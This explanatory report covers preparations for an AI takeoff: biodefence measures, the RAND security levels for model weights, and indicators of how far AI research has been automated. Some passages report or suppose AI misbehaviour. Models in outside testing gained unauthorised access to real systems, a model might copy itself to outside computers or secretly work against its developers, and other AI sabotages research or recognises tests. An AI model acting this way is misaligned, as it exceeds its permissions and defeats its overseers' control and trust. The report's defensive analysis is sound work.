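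The list makes the defenders' position look slightly worse than it is. The number of possible pathogens matters a great deal when choosing a vaccine, but much less when buying air filters. Individual defences also don't have to be perfect, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, masks that halve transmission reduce that to 1.5, and cleaner air that halves it again reduces it to 0.75.

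RAND's August 2026 report on biosecurity in the AI era recommends layers of defence. Its nine measures would restrict dangerous information, make materials harder to obtain, detect misuse and deter attackers, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. The report also treats preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack on a well-protected country would achieve less. That might deter a government, but it wouldn't stop an accident or a person who doesn't weigh the odds.

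### The Covid-19 vaccine took two days to design

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated, with that vaccine or another, 500 days after the sequence was published.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Would faster research have helped? |
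|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 | Yes |
| Making a first batch and checking its safety | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Partly |
| Small trials, and preparing the large one | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Partly |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 27 July to 16 November | 112 | Very little |
| Final data, review and US authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 | Very little |
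| Vaccinating half of US adults | 18 December to 25 May 2021 | 158 | Very little |

Moderna's vaccine uses mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. The recipient's cells follow the instructions, and the immune system learns to recognise the piece they make. War on the Rocks (2026) says scientists can write the instructions within hours of getting a pathogen's sequence. An AI that had written them instantly would have saved Moderna two days.

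AI might have saved more time in the next two stages, for example by choosing a dose or planning the trials. But volunteers received their two doses four weeks apart. In the large trial, researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers caught Covid to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. If AI had halved each of the first three stages, which is a generous assumption, the 500 days would have become 401.

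Scientists could design a Covid-19 vaccine in two days because they had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target and how to keep it in a stable shape. HIV still had no vaccine when Covid-19 appeared, despite nearly four decades of research. If an engineered pathogen were as difficult to vaccinate against as HIV, research could be the slowest stage, and AI could shorten it by years.

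Money and organisation shortened the later stages. The US government paid companies to manufacture doses before the trials had ended, and accepted that it might have to throw them away. Setting up trial sites in advance could shorten these stages further next time.

### Respirators and protective suits

Until a vaccine arrives, the people who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies need other protection. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, puts the number of such workers in the United States at about 16 million and recommends one elastomeric half-mask respirator for each. This is a reusable mask with a flexible seal and replaceable filters. In tests by a US government institute, at least some models reduced the particles a wearer breathed in by a factor of about 200. The study assumes that a model that also filters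 exhaled air would reduce the particles an infected wearer breathes out by the same factor.

Masks and air cleaning multiply each other's effect. The requirement is

P(in) × P(out) × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour

where P(in) is the protection factor of a worker's mask, P(out) that of an infected person's mask, and λ the number of times an hour that the room's air is replaced or cleaned. The figure of 100,000 is their rough target for a very severe outbreak. If everyone wears the recommended mask, the first two terms multiply to 40,000, and the room needs 2.5 air changes an hour. If the masks filter only incoming air, the room needs 500, which is far beyond ordinary ventilation.

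Each part of this system has had some testing, but the whole system has not. The calculation assumes that workers never take their masks off indoors. Patel and colleagues suggest a trial in isolated military barracks during outbreaks of ordinary respiratory infections. If the infections spread anyway, the system would need rethinking, but even if they didn't, it might still fail against a worse pathogen.

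The price of the masks depends on how soon a government wants them. Buying 16 million masks over three to five years would cost $400 million, at about $25 each. For delivery within one year, Patel and colleagues double their estimate to $50 each, because American factories probably couldn't make that many without expanding quickly. A government that waits for a clear warning would therefore pay twice as much, and with only six months' warning it probably couldn't buy enough at any price.

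The US national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks in 2022, according to *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. The proposal counts about 50 million essential workers, far more than RAND does, and at one mask a day each they would use up the stockpile in under 11 days. Factories can take months to increase supply, according to the Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025). Patel and colleagues know of no evidence that the country has enough reusable masks that filter exhaled air. In *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), the Center for Health Security proposed a first purchase of 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, which would equip one in 80 of RAND's vital workers.

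National policy doesn't seem to be closing the gap. *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), from the US preparedness agency ASPR, explains that the national stockpile prioritises specialised medicines and other countermeasures, many of which are hard to buy commercially. ASPR is encouraging states to build their own stocks, but FAS reports that many states had already begun getting rid of masks they bought in 2020.

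Winning political support could take longer than manufacturing. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* envisages a campaign of two or three years to persuade a single government to commit to a stockpile. With another year for delivery, the lead time would be three or four years. FAS wanted the White House pandemic office to coordinate its plan, but officials paused that office's operations in June 2025, according to HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026). A new mask design also needs government approval, but the average wait fell from 100 days in 2024 to 65 from mid-May 2025, according to the manufacturers' association AMMA (2026).

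Masks would not be enough against a pathogen that persisted in the environment. For that case, Patel and colleagues consider suits that enclose the whole body, and shelters that keep filtered air at a slightly higher pressure than outside so that leaks flow outwards. They don't recommend buying either in bulk yet, because engineers first need to build prototypes and answer basic questions about how well they work. AI could help with the designs, but people would still have to test the suits and shelters and then manufacture millions of them.

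### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters trap the particles in it, and ultraviolet light inactivates the pathogens. Engineers compare these methods using equivalent air changes per hour. A rate of one removes or inactivates about 63% of the airborne pathogens in a room within an hour, and a rate of 2.5 removes or inactivates about 92%.

Patel and colleagues base their cost estimate on a portable filter that researchers improvised from a household fan for about $70. It delivered roughly 1,200 cubic metres of clean air an hour. If each of the 16 million workers occupies 100 square metres under a three-metre ceiling, together they need 12 billion cubic metres of clean air an hour, or 10 million such units. That would cost about $500 million over several years, or $1 billion within one year. These units are a good emergency measure because people could assemble them at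 home, but everyone would be looking for the same fans and filters at once.

Ultraviolet lamps can clean air without pushing it through a filter. Conventional germicidal light can injure eyes and skin, so some hospitals shine it only into the air above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength of around 222 nanometres, which penetrates skin and eyes less deeply. Within exposure limits, people may be able to stay in the room while the lamps are on.

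The evidence for lamps is strongest in the laboratory. Excimerlight (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, reports that its far-ultraviolet lamps reduced three kinds of bacteria by more than 94% within 15 minutes, but its tests did not measure whether fewer people fell ill. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) announces pilots intended to measure this for older, overhead lamps. These lamps achieved reductions of up to 99.7% in tests at the University of Leeds, but an effect is much harder to show in a hospital, where patients and staff can catch an infection in many places.

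Installing lamps widely would take years. Excimerlight says it can make 10,000 to 30,000 units a month. At the higher rate, making 10 million, one for each of RAND's portable filters, would take almost 28 years. A lamp may replace more or less than one filter, and other companies make them too, but the industry would have to grow greatly before most vital workplaces could have one. The US government is spending $150 million on new technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). If the technology works, it could also reduce influenza and other everyday infections, so the money would not be wasted if no engineered pandemic came.

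### Detecting an unknown pathogen

Earlier detection leaves more time for every other defence. If cases double each week, an outbreak discovered four weeks sooner will have infected a sixteenth as many people. Vaccine designers can't begin until somebody has sequenced the pathogen.

Doctors usually discover a new disease by noticing unusual symptoms, which doesn't work when people spread it long before they feel ill. HIV had been spreading since at least 1959, but doctors didn't report the first unusual cluster of cases until 1981. Standard laboratory tests mostly look for known pathogens.

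A more general method is metagenomic sequencing, in which machines read whatever genetic material a sample contains and analysts look for anything unfamiliar or growing quickly. Patel and colleagues propose doing this every day with aircraft wastewater from ten major international airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Their programme would read 145 billion short pieces of genetic material and 16 million longer ones a day. During Covid-19, scientists used wastewater to follow variants of a virus they already knew, which is easier than recognising a new one. The proposal is a reasonable extension of a working method, but nobody has tested it at that scale against a real unknown pathogen.

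Current coverage is broad but uneven. More than 110 countries have strengthened their genetic surveillance through an international network, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. The Pandemic Fund, which WHO and the World Bank set up after Covid-19, has awarded over $1.2 billion for projects in 98 countries, though the money also pays for laboratories and training. WHO calls the progress fragile.

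A detection network needs to operate before an outbreak because analysts have to know what ordinary samples look like, and they can't collect that baseline later. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics. The software can improve overnight, and a better program would immediately make an existing network more sensitive, but it couldn't find anything in samples that nobody took.

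### Standby vaccine factories

A standby factory keeps staff, equipment and raw materials ready for an emergency, either by making other products in the meantime or by accepting payment to stay partly idle. The approach suits mRNA because most of the manufacturing process stays the same whatever instructions the mRNA carries. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) calls for a national network of plants that could switch from peacetime research to emergency production within days. This remains a goal. Vaccination would also depend on ingredients, glass vials and people to give the injections, as it did during Covid-19.

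The European Commission announced in 2023 that it had reserved capacity for up to 325 million vaccine doses a year, at about €160 million a year. That is cheap, at roughly 50 cents for each dose the factories could make, but giving two doses to each of the EU's roughly 450 million people would take almost three years with this reserve alone.

Progress elsewhere is mixed. WHO supports a centre in Cape Town that shares mRNA technology with manufacturers in other countries. The US agency ASPR is working with 14 companies to make critical medicines domestically, according to its report *Strengthening America’s Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). The work includes capacity to produce prefilled syringes for the whole population, which would help with one of the slow steps after a vaccine exists. But in August 2025 the US health department announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth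 almost $500 million.

Factories take years to build, and emergency capacity deteriorates if nobody uses it. Patel and colleagues guess that the United States would need five to ten years to build surge capacity for masks and air cleaners. They think only steady government orders would make this capacity reliable, since private customers are unlikely to buy that much in normal times. Similarly, a vaccine plant mothballed for ten years may still have its building, but its trained workers will have found other jobs.

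### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis screening might prevent an outbreak, whereas the other measures limit the damage from one. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check the customer and compare the order with known dangerous sequences before making it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

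Screening works best against sequences that somebody has already listed. AI can design sequences that differ greatly from known ones but do the same thing, so screening for similarity may miss them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* concludes that fixed lists won't be enough and warns that efforts to expand them could fall behind. Screening is inexpensive compared with vaccine factories. Much of the burden is staff time for checking suspicious orders and delays for researchers whose work turns out to be harmless.

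Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because a malicious customer can look for a company that doesn't screen orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has estimated that its members, who have agreed to screen, account for about 80% of world capacity. Laboratories can also increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines, and a machine sold without screening this year may still be in use during a takeoff. The duty to screen, and a way to send updates to every machine, should therefore come early. Developers can then improve the lists and software as better methods appear, including ones that later AI invents.

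### What can wait

Vaccine design is the best measure to defer, since nobody can tailor a vaccine to an unknown pathogen. Public guidance can also wait for evidence about how the disease spreads and whom it harms most. An AI system could translate new advice into every language on the day officials agree on it.

Deciding who gets masks first should mostly wait too, but Patel and colleagues want a distribution plan in advance that begins with the workers who make and deliver the protective equipment, because everyone else's supply depends on them. The legal authority to reserve masks for vital workers nationwide would also take time to secure, because it would need a new law or a presidential order. The US national stockpile sends supplies to states that ask for them, and each state decides who receives them.

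American employers who hand out reusable respirators normally have to arrange medical evaluations and complete other time-consuming steps. FAS suggests that regulators announce beforehand under what conditions they would relax these requirements. Regulators could still decide during the outbreak whether those conditions had been met, but employers would know what to expect. Fit testing, which checks that a mask seals against the wearer's face, also needs equipment, and Patel and colleagues recommend buying enough to test all 16 million workers within a week.

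### Do stockpiles expire, or meet the wrong threat?

Filters typically last two to five years in storage, and the masks themselves five to ten, so a government that bought its whole stockpile now could have to throw much of it away before any attack. But replacement is affordable. Replacing RAND's $400 million worth of masks every five years would cost $80 million a year. FAS estimates about $3 per worker per year, or $48 million for 16 million workers. Hospitals could also use the oldest stock first and replace it, so that less expired. Reusable masks take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of disposable ones.

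The expiry of filters matters least if the takeoff comes soon. Filters with a five-year life bought in December 2026 would last until the end of 2031, well past the dates forecast in November 2026. Someone who expects a takeoff in the 2040s has a better case for waiting to buy, although ordinary pandemics can happen in the meantime.

Specialised medicines carry the greatest risk of preparing for the wrong threat. An antitoxin for one poison is useless against another, and a vaccine made in advance may not match the pathogen that arrives. A mask or air filter, by contrast, traps particles of the right size whether they carry a familiar virus or an engineered one. *The four pillars*, an online essay on defence against catastrophic pandemics, argues that the airway is the weakest point in the body's defences, because people can't stop breathing for long and can sterilise water, food and surfaces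 more easily than air. Wealthy countries have largely controlled waterborne diseases but still suffer respiratory pandemics.

The case for physical barriers such as masks and clean air is strong for airborne diseases, which are also the ones most likely to spread quickly through a modern city. Masks would do little against a disease carried by insects, and they wouldn't be enough against one that persisted in the environment. Barriers also depend on how people behave. A worker who removes a mask to eat lunch in a crowded room loses most of its protection. Air-cleaning equipment avoids part of this problem because nobody has to remember to use it, but it works only in buildings that already have it.

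## Protecting model weights from theft

An AI model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them without removing the original, and the developer may never notice. Even if it does, it can't get the model back, because the thief can keep copies on many computers in another country. Most of the developer's safeguards also stop working. Programs that watch for misuse run on the developer's own machines, and a thief can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

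*What's the short timeline plan?*, an online essay about what to do if AI can replace a top researcher by 2027, lists only two minimum requirements: the weights must be secure, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be secretly working against its developers. If somebody steals the model, or the model copies itself to outside computers, there is no guarantee that anyone is using the alignment methods researchers developed for it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about governments. Officials can order a company to shut a model down, but the order won't stop a thief abroad from running it. The paper therefore recommends putting protections in place before anyone develops a sufficiently capable system.

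Theft can also make a slowdown less effective. If a company stops work for six months because its newest model behaves dangerously, a rival that has already stolen the model can spend those months improving it. A company that suspects a theft therefore has a strong reason not to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants developers to slow down enough to be careful, but also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He can have both only if those states can't copy the American models.

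The first convincing evidence that a company needed better security may be the theft itself, which leaves no warning time at all.

### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the scale that most discussions of weight security use. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. The report also estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

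| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies |

The step to SL5 is very large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for years with up to $1 billion and use access that their government has built up over decades. According to the standard, even an SL5 defence only "could plausibly" hold against them.

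How much security a company needs depends on what its models can do. *What's the short timeline plan?* calls for at least SL4 by the time AI can replace a top researcher. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 for a company close to fully automating its research. Such a company's best model would be worth more for in-house research than for what customers would pay to use it, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it.

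### What takes years

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first draft of the standard mainly covers the work that has to start years ahead.

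The draft calls for a research network with no connection to the outside world. Smaller enclaves inside it would hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave, so a thief who defeated every other protection still couldn't get the weights out quickly.

As a hypothetical example, if the weights take up one terabyte and the line out of the enclave is limited to 100 kilobytes a second, copying them takes about 116 days, and the defenders have that long to notice. The same line can carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a small research team but far too little for a public service. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day. That is about 40 terabytes of text, enough traffic to hide 40 copies of the weights every day. A tight limit therefore suits a model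 that the company keeps to itself much better than one it sells.

It also makes it harder to train one model in several places. Under the draft, somebody has to carry out anything too large for the line on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible this way. Companies now do such training over public high-speed networks. Attackers can intercept that traffic, as the US standards agency NIST warns in draft guidance described in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Nobody yet knows whether encryption can protect long-distance links well enough from state attackers.

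The buildings take even longer. The draft borrows from American rules for rooms that hold classified information, including shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off and entrances that stop one person from following another in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that ordinary data centre standards rarely require enough of this shielding. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, such features are cheaper to include at the start and sometimes impossible to add later. Companies are building data centres at record speed, and many that they finish without shielding in 2027 will still be running in the 2030s.

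Trusted chips also take a long time to develop. Ideally, the weights would be readable only inside the AI chip, so that an intruder who controlled the rest of the computer would see only encrypted data. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly achieve this, but they rely on the computer's main processor for some of the protection, and commercial designs don't try to stop someone with physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues say new security features take years to develop, and AI companies have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip. Much of the supply chain is also abroad, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving it to the United States would take years, "time we may not have".

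The draft sorts employees into five vetting tiers and requires interviews with both the employee and their references for the most sensitive jobs. It also requires two people to be present in the most protected areas. A private company can't legally investigate its staff the way a government does before granting a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5, or whether companies will need classified contracts or new legislation.

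Estimates of the total lead time run from two to five years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggested that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a two-to-three-year national programme led from the White House. It expects the full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, which is a lot for a security measure but less than the hundreds of billions a year that American companies already plan to spend on data centres.

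A two-year programme started today would finish at the end of 2028. If the November forecasts are right, that is too late for the model that most needs SL5, unless its developer delays it.

Securing only the facilities that run finished models, and not those that train them, may be a partial solution. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that engineers can already build such facilities to SL5 with proven technology. The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system and on devices that let data through in only one direction. Users would have to accept fixed software and very limited connections, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergencies and trials. IFP similarly wants small prototypes that could protect a model if its developer discovers after training that letting it be stolen would be too dangerous. Construction may still be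 slow, since RAND's next steps are detailed design and prototyping. The weights would also still be at risk during training, which would happen somewhere less secure.

### What companies can do in months

No company publishes its security level. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Developers had not promised anything higher. According to IFP, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for a comparable danger.

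Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April 2026 the company's security team concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and started a company-wide effort. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters unless someone had allowed it, and made internal services prove their identity to one another. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

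So a determined company can make large improvements in two or three months without building anything. The list also shows how much was left to do, because blocking outgoing traffic by default is an ordinary precaution and falls far short of having no outside connection. A fast effort also covers only the dangers people have thought of. Anthropic admits that this one missed the testing of its models, especially testing by outside organisations, during which models gained unauthorised access to real systems that July.

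On 30 November Amodei announced further security measures. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods as well as its weights, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company delayed its next model by at least six weeks, partly to make time for such work. Six weeks is enough time to patch many security issues, but almost none of the items in the SL5 draft could be completed that quickly.

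Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates of the delay. It still accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic's stock market prospectus also mentioned a delay to protect the weights from theft, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is decent evidence that Anthropic did the work, but not that the work would stop an intelligence agency.

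A reasonable guess is that the leading companies are now around SL3, with some of their most sensitive systems better protected. Nothing public suggests that any of them has reached SL5. They have to keep improving just to stay at the same level, because each level is defined by the attackers it can stop, and AI is making attackers more capable. If AI gives a criminal gang the skills of a state agency, a system that used to stop criminal gangs will no longer stop that one.

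### How much AI shortens the work

The 18,000 fixes are the best evidence so far that AI can shorten the lead time of security work. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported that Anthropic used its own models to search its infrastructure for weaknesses. Anthropic is also replacing outside software it depends on with its own, which its model Claude is helping it write faster. Rewriting software to remove a dependency used to take so much work that companies mostly accepted the risk.

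The number shows how many problems were repaired, but not how serious they were or how many remain, and an attacker may need only one. Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI was finding across the industry, so the number is probably better evidence that ordinary software is weak than that Anthropic's has become strong.

Finding flaws is also much faster than getting them fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) separately reports that Anthropic found 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, which outsiders maintain, and had confirmation of a patch for 629, or about 12%. Some of the others may have been fixed without Anthropic hearing of it, and many reports were probably recent. Still, Anthropic's staff can find a flaw in the company's own systems, decide to fix it and install the repair themselves, while for open-source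 projects they have to wait for a volunteer to read the report and then for every user to update.

That delay matters more now because attackers have AI too. From January 2027 Anthropic will give software makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, instead of 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, which Anthropic no longer believes. Google's security researchers are also cutting their deadline to 30 days, in two steps, by January 2028. AI-assisted searching for flaws clearly benefits a company that has already patched its systems, but it may leave a company that takes three months to install an update worse off than before.

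AI can therefore make much of the software work a real-time measure, but not the buildings, chips or staff vetting. Monitoring may also stay difficult. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that tools that work in ordinary offices may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that operators hesitate to shut a cluster down because lost computing time is expensive.

Relying on AI for this work is also difficult because the model may be one of the things the security has to contain. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, an AI research assistant suggests ways to make its own container more secure, and the scientists don't always understand why the suggestions should work. A company can reduce this risk by using an older, better-understood model to write the security software and a different model to attack it. This is safest before the company's models are clever enough to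 hide a flaw despite these precautions.

### Other ways to catch up

Spending on weight security may achieve little if rivals can catch up without stealing the weights. One way to do so is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can often get those outputs as a customer. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a single campaign of 151 million exchanges, attributed to Alibaba.

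ChinaTalk also collects estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese companies. The research group Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so this is also a rough guide to how far open models lag. IFP calculates that without distillation, the Chinese lag would be about 13 months, based on past trends and the top American companies having about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Distillation cuts that lag by about 6.5 months, or half. The evidence for that share is thin, and other estimates vary a good deal.

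If a rival is only seven months behind, stealing the weights gains it at most seven months by this measure. A critic could fairly ask whether that is worth tens of billions of dollars.

The measure understates the gain because it compares public releases. Companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. A thief can take such a model on the day training ends, while distillers have to wait until they can query it. Companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious customers have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around this. Distillers can still learn from the code a model writes and the actions it takes, which customers have to see. Distillation is now easier than theft,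 but theft will become more attractive if the new defences hold.

A seven-month gap could also mean much more during a fast takeoff. At ten times today's pace, the leader would make almost six years' worth of today's progress in that time. This assumes that the rival doesn't speed up. If distillation kept the rival the same amount of progress behind, as it roughly has so far, the gap would shrink to three weeks, and theft would gain the rival only that much time. The size of the gap depends on whether the leader releases its models. A company that automates its research with an unreleased model gives rivals very little to learn from, so the larger gap is more likely in an intelligence explosion.

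A thief would still need compute to run the stolen weights. With a sixteenth of OpenAI's compute, it could run the equivalent of about 1.25 million expert researchers, compared with the 20 million that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI. Export controls on chips help to preserve this disadvantage. But the thief could still have, within days, the equivalent of hundreds of times the few thousand people a frontier company employs today.

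The case for SL5 is therefore strongest for clusters where companies use unreleased models to do AI research. These clusters are easier to isolate because they don't need to serve millions of customers. A developer that can't afford to rebuild all its data centres could start with them.

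## Measuring how far AI research has been automated

Outsiders have the least visibility into the computing clusters that most need protection, those where unreleased models do AI research. This is a problem for every real-time measure, because each one needs a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that puts the measure into effect. For example, a government might plan to require outside approval for new models once AI does most of the research at a leading company. If officials learn a year late that this has happened, the requirement will start a year late, which may be too late.

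Companies use their strongest models in-house before releasing them, and may never release some. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Counting unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration of the company's progress from 1.7 to 1.9 times, Infobae reported. Public tests would be insufficient even if companies released every model immediately. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, these tests show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one.

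### A baseline from before the acceleration

Measuring how much research has sped up requires knowing how fast it went before, and some of that information can't be collected later. METR ran into this problem with experiments in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) reported in February that in a later round, developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Presumably people who rely on AI every day are reluctant to work without it, and their gains matter most.

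Companies can reconstruct part of the baseline from old records. Code archives show who wrote what, and Anthropic rates the automation of its research from Slack messages and other internal documents, a method it can also apply to past months. But no archive shows how long last year's work would have taken without AI. In another survey, METR (2026) had to rely on people's memories. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. To get a better baseline, a company has to keep assigning some tasks to people working without AI, while it still has people who can do them.

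### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators.

| Indicator | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Tests are tidier than real research |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Expensive, and results depend on the people |
| Staged sabotage by an AI told to misbehave | How often the company would catch it | Says nothing about unprompted sabotage |
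| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How closely people need to watch AI | Models increasingly recognise tests |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | The pace of software progress | Doesn't identify the cause |
| Staff surveys | Which teams AI helps most | People misjudge their own gains |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether people still set the direction | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking AI's work | Misses thinking away from the screen |
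| Defects in AI's work | Errors that get past reviewers | Companies may define defects differently |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | Leaves out undetected attempts |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Hiring also depends on money and strategy |
| Division of compute between uses | A shift towards running AI researchers | Also depends on demand from customers |
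| Compute's share of research spending | A shift from paying people to paying for machines | Also rises with chip prices |
| What AI may do without approval | How much autonomy the rules allow | Practice may differ from the rules |

Test scores can rise before AI takes over the work, so they may give early warning, but nobody knows how to use them to predict when that will happen. Many of the other measures show automation only after it has happened. Companies already keep spending and staffing figures for their accounts, so these are easy to produce. They are also among the most commercially sensitive measures, so the paper suggests that governments collect some of them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

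According to Chan and colleagues, officials judging whether an explosion is likely would need to know how companies divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists could use those figures to improve their estimates of r, the returns to research effort. To notice that an explosion has begun, officials would need to know the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. To judge the risk of losing control, they would need to know how companies decide to use a new model more widely in-house, which important decisions it influences, who checks it and what has gone wrong.

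The indicators are much more informative together. If compute takes a growing share of a company's spending, the company may just be doing bigger training runs. If it is also running far more AI agents internally, and its algorithms are improving faster with the same number of researchers, automation is a much more likely explanation.

### What the companies have published

The best-known figure is the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a popular misreading by explaining that the figure measures code merged into the company's production software, not how many engineers have handed over their work. The figure also doesn't measure how much research is automated, because AI could write all the code for an experiment that a person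 thought of, designed and interpreted.

Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that, given this increase, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

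In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a scale that sorts the company's research and development work into six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* instead gives a starting figure of less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured.

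The 26% figure depends heavily on where raters draw the line between collaborating and leading. At least 64% of the work was at the collaborating level, so if raters had classed a tenth of that work as leading, the 26% would have become 32%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The figure also doesn't measure how important each part of the work is. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

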